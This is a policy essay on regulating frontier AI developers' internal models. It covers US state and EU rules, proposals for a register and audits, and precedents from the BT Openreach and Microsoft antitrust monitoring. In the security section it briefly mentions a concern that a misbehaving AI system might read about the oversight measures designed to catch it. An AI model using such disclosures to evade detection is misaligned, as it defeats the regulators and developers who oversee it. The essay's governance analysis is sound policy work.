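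The office would need more people to check such a list. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the office's first permanent appointment in September. Registration opened on 10 November, and a week later the state's Attorney General announced a separate unit, which was still hiring, to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

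On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the auditor must get all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company must publish a high-level summary.

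The Illinois auditor checks whether the company followed its own safety framework. If Northgate's framework promised a complete list of internal models, the auditor would have to check whether Northgate kept that promise. But Northgate writes the framework and could leave the promise out.

### The European Union

The EU has much heavier penalties and some powers to investigate. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test a model itself or through independent experts, and fine a company that refuses or gives misleading answers.

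The AI Act also contains something close to a register. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or once the provider knows that it will. The Commission publishes a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk. If Northgate trained N5 on its full cluster in 29 days, the model would pass the threshold on the fourth day, so the notice would be due before training ended.

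The Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on the model being placed on the market, so it is unclear whether they apply to one that never goes on sale. Kwon and Casper argue that many internal models count anyway, because one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory notes at its start) treats a model as placed on the market when the provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Companies nearly always connect an internal model to tools and data before using it, which would meet that description.

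However, the same recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Northgate would say N5's research fits the exception, and the Commission could answer that N5 is building Northgate's next product. If the staff who use N5 are all in California, Northgate could also argue that it has put nothing into service in the EU.

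Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise to assess risks throughout a model's life. But Kwon and Casper note that detailed reports on capabilities are due only when a model reaches the market. For a model used only inside the company, the regulator mainly gets a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

### Federal access before release

The executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the federal government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. Because this access is voluntary and tied to a release, Northgate would never have to show the government N5.

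The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights. The bill's main sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying, and it defines deployment as releasing the model from the developer's custody. The ban would therefore have little effect on a company that kept its model in-house.

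### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper group the weaknesses of these rules into three gaps. One is *scope ambiguity*, the disputes over whether the rules cover internal use at all. Another is *static compliance*: the rules are written for a finished product that a company assesses once and then sells, but an internal model may get new training every day. In their example, a company assesses a model in January, changes it throughout February and has a very different system by March, but reports nothing because it judged each change too small to matter.

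Quarterly reports can also miss the leads that a duty to share is meant to prevent. N5 has been better than N4 for six weeks. If reports are due every 91 days and the six weeks began at a random point in the cycle, there is a 49/91 (54%) chance that no report was due in that time.

Information asymmetry is the worst gap for a completeness check, because customers, researchers and competitors can all observe a public model, but nobody outside the company sees an internal one. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator needs to know about a model to show that the law covers it, but can demand that information only once the law applies. The Department of Energy could ask for N5's weights under the Senate bill if it knew that N5 existed. New York's registration partly solves this, since the state will know which companies to ask, but not which models to ask about.

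### What researchers want companies to report

Two proposals from 2026 would fill in details the laws leave out. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), would have companies report on any internal system that is riskier than everything they have released. A system qualifies if it is more capable, has fewer safeguards or was trained in a way that makes bad behaviour harder to rule out. N5 would qualify under the first test, and Northgate's unrestricted version of N4 under the second.

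The company would have to update its report within 14 days of a change that undermined its argument for safety, and to report every quarter regardless. At Anthropic's recent pace of 1.9 AECI points a month, a company's best model would improve by about 0.9 points in 14 days and 5.7 in a quarter. The guide also asks companies to compare internal models with public ones and to explain any evidence they leave out, so that readers can tell deliberate omissions from oversights.

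*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* lists fifteen questions about capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. A few would help an inspector enforce a duty to share, such as what fraction of the company's internal computing for running models goes to internal models, and whether an internal model is a fine-tuned or distilled version of a public one. The paper counts the difference in capability between internal and public models among its four most important disclosures.

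Both proposals focus on safety, so some of their choices don't suit a completeness check. IAPS lets a company with several similar models report only on the riskiest. The other paper considered asking how many internal models were in use and for how long, but ranked these questions below others. An inspector looking for N5 would ask them first. The paper concedes that outsiders may be unable to verify the answers, but argues that companies have only weak incentives to mislead because the reports leave a written record. That seems too optimistic under a duty to share, where an honest answer could oblige the company to hand over its best model.

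### The least a completeness check would need

The smallest workable scheme would probably have five parts, all of them missing or incomplete in current law.

**A register of models** would give each model's internal name, a hash of its weights, the model it came from, the computing power used to train it, its test scores and the date anyone first used it for real work. The register should cover every model above a set level of capability, such as three index points below the shared model. A company can avoid learning how capable a model is by not testing it, so large training runs and heavy use should trigger a test. Kwon and Casper suggest a limit on the total computation a company uses to run a model, which is easier to verify than a judgement about how important the model is. If the limit were ten billion tokens, Northgate's directors would reach it in ten days.

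The developer should have a duty to keep the register up to date. The 14 days in the IAPS guide look reasonable for most changes, but a new model that scores above the shared one should go on the register before staff use it for research, because the developer gains an advantage from the first day of use.

A named officer would sign a statement certifying that the register is complete and describing the search behind that conclusion. US law already requires the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their accounts, and knowingly signing a false certificate can lead to prison. The duty to search matters because of exceptions for honest mistakes, like the one in SB 53. Without that duty, an officer could deliberately avoid asking about omissions and still sign in good faith.

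**Access to training records.** Inspectors would need the job logs, checkpoints, usage records and cloud bills, and the right to question engineers. They should be able to request these without first suspecting a breach, which would avoid the circularity that Kwon and Casper describe. The power should extend to cloud providers and come with a duty to keep the records. SB 53 requires companies to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but it doesn't cover training logs.

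**Penalties that outweigh the gain.** A fine *F* deters a company that cares only about money if

*p* × *F* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of getting caught and *G* is what the company gains by cheating. Suppose hiding N5 is worth $50 million to Northgate and the chance of discovery is 10%. The fine would have to exceed $500 million. California's $1 million would deter only a secret worth less than $100,000. The EU's 3% reaches $500 million for a company with about $17 billion in yearly turnover. If inspections raised the chance of discovery to 50%, a fine of just over $100 million would be enough, so a state that doesn't want enormous fines has to pay for inspectors.

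Kwon and Casper mention other penalties, such as making executives personally liable or stopping a company from releasing products until it complies internally. A ban on releases would be an odd punishment for failing to share, because it would leave outsiders with even less access.

### Trade secrets, security and cost

Companies have good reasons to dislike such a register, because it would reveal when a new model was coming, how much computing power it took and which older model it was built on. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* accepts that competitors could use this to work out a company's research strategy, and that news of a large shift towards internal use might lead them to speed up their own development. It proposes giving regulators and auditors the details and the public summaries, in some cases after a delay.

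This answers most of the objection when the recipient is the regulator. California and New York already exempt reports on internal use from their public records laws. The answer is weaker when the recipients are rivals, because they will learn something from any verdict. If an inspector announces that Northgate has a model well ahead of N4, competitors will know that such a model is possible. But a duty to share would give them the model itself, so the announcement adds little to what they would soon learn.

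Security is a stronger objection. A central list of every company's best unreleased models would interest foreign intelligence services, and inspectors could be bribed or hacked. But the register needs only hashes, dates and scores, not the weights, and inspectors could read the more sensitive records on the company's premises. Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange confidential AI reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. IAPS raises a newer concern, that a misbehaving AI system might read about the measures meant to catch it, and suggests considering this when deciding what to redact.

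Each extra recipient of the model gives thieves another place to steal it from, and a well-guarded register doesn't reduce that risk.

The cost seems manageable for the largest companies. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* gives no estimate, but predicts that most of the work will come at the start, when a company inventories its internal models. If inspection took twenty specialists at $500,000 each, it would cost $10 million a year, or about 7% of the cost of renting the chips for one run of 10²⁶ FLOP. New York already charges large developers for the cost of its office. Small companies would find such a bill harder to pay, which is a reason to keep a revenue threshold like California's.

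### BT and equivalence of inputs

Regulators in other industries have faced a similar problem, where a dominant company had to give its rivals what it used itself. In 2005 the British telecoms company BT owned most of the country's local phone lines and competed with firms that rented them. To avoid a wider competition inquiry, BT gave the regulator, Ofcom, binding undertakings. It moved the local network into a separate division, Openreach, which had to serve BT's retail business and its rivals alike.

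For the main products, the standard was *equivalence of inputs*, which meant that BT's businesses had to buy the same product as everyone else, at the same price, on the same timescale and through the same ordering systems. A board inside BT, with a majority of independent members, monitored compliance and reported breaches to Ofcom. The monitors could compare how quickly Openreach connected and repaired lines for BT and for others. There were so many orders that a consistent difference would have been hard to explain as chance.

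The best-known failure involved BT's Openreach division, which owed customers compensation when it delivered high-speed business lines late but could extend a deadline if the customer agreed. In 2013 and 2014 it wrongly assumed in many cases that customers had agreed, extended the deadlines and paid less compensation. Ofcom fined BT £42 million in March 2017, more than two years after the practice ended, and BT expected to pay about £300 million to the companies affected. An AI developer could similarly move a deadline by deciding for itself when a model counts as finished, so the register should record the date of first use.

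Equal treatment on existing products also left BT free to decide what to build. Ofcom concluded in 2016 that Openreach still had an incentive to favour BT when making large decisions, such as where to invest. BT agreed the next year to make Openreach a legally separate company, and Ofcom set up a unit to monitor it.

### Microsoft's interface documents

Monitors of Microsoft had a harder technical job. To make their server software work with Windows as well as Microsoft's own did, rivals needed documents describing how Microsoft's programs communicated with each other. A US court judgment in November 2002 and a European Commission decision in March 2004 ordered Microsoft to provide such information.

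The American judgment created a committee of three technical experts with access to Microsoft's source code and staff. The committee and its engineers checked the documents partly by trying to build working software from them, and kept finding gaps and errors. In response, the court extended its supervision, which was due to end in 2007 but lasted until May 2011.

The European Commission appointed a computer scientist, Neil Barrett, as monitoring trustee. He concluded in 2005 that programmers could not use Microsoft's documents for real development. The Commission fined Microsoft €280.5 million in July 2006, at €1.5 million for each day of delay. In 2008 it fined Microsoft another €899 million for charging too much for the information, and a court later reduced this fine to €860 million. The Commission considered that Microsoft had complied only from October 2007, 43 months after the original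 decision.

In September 2007, a European court ruled that the European Commission had no legal basis for giving its monitoring trustee independent access to Microsoft's staff, documents and source code, or for making Microsoft pay all the trustee's costs. A law on AI sharing should therefore state who may inspect and who pays.

A later case shows the danger of relying on a company's own reports. Microsoft had promised to offer European Windows users a choice of web browsers, and in December 2011 it reported that it was doing so. But an update had left out the choice screen, and about 15 million users did not see it over 14 months. Microsoft called this a technical error, and the Commission fined it €561 million in 2013. An officer at an AI company could also sign an inaccurate register in good faith.

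### How AI differs

BT's rivals ordered the same lines as BT's own businesses, and Microsoft's rivals could buy Windows and see that Microsoft's servers worked better with it than theirs did. In both cases, the rivals knew which product to complain about, whereas Northgate's rivals have never seen N5. Microsoft's monitors could also compare a document with the source code it described, but nobody can tell how capable a model is by reading its weights. A delay of 43 months, already a problem for server software, would cover many generations of AI models.

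Equivalence of inputs would still be worth trying for parity. A rule could require Northgate's staff to use N4 through the same service as outsiders, with the same safeguards, limits and prices, instead of relying on a measurement of how much better equipped the staff are. If a safeguard blocked legitimate work, Northgate's own engineers would complain. The company would need exceptions, because its engineers can't train or repair a model through a customer account. It could log the model, the person and the reason for each exception, and an inspector could read the log. If the log showed hundreds of engineers using N5 every day for "repairs", the inspector would have good grounds to ask for details of that work.
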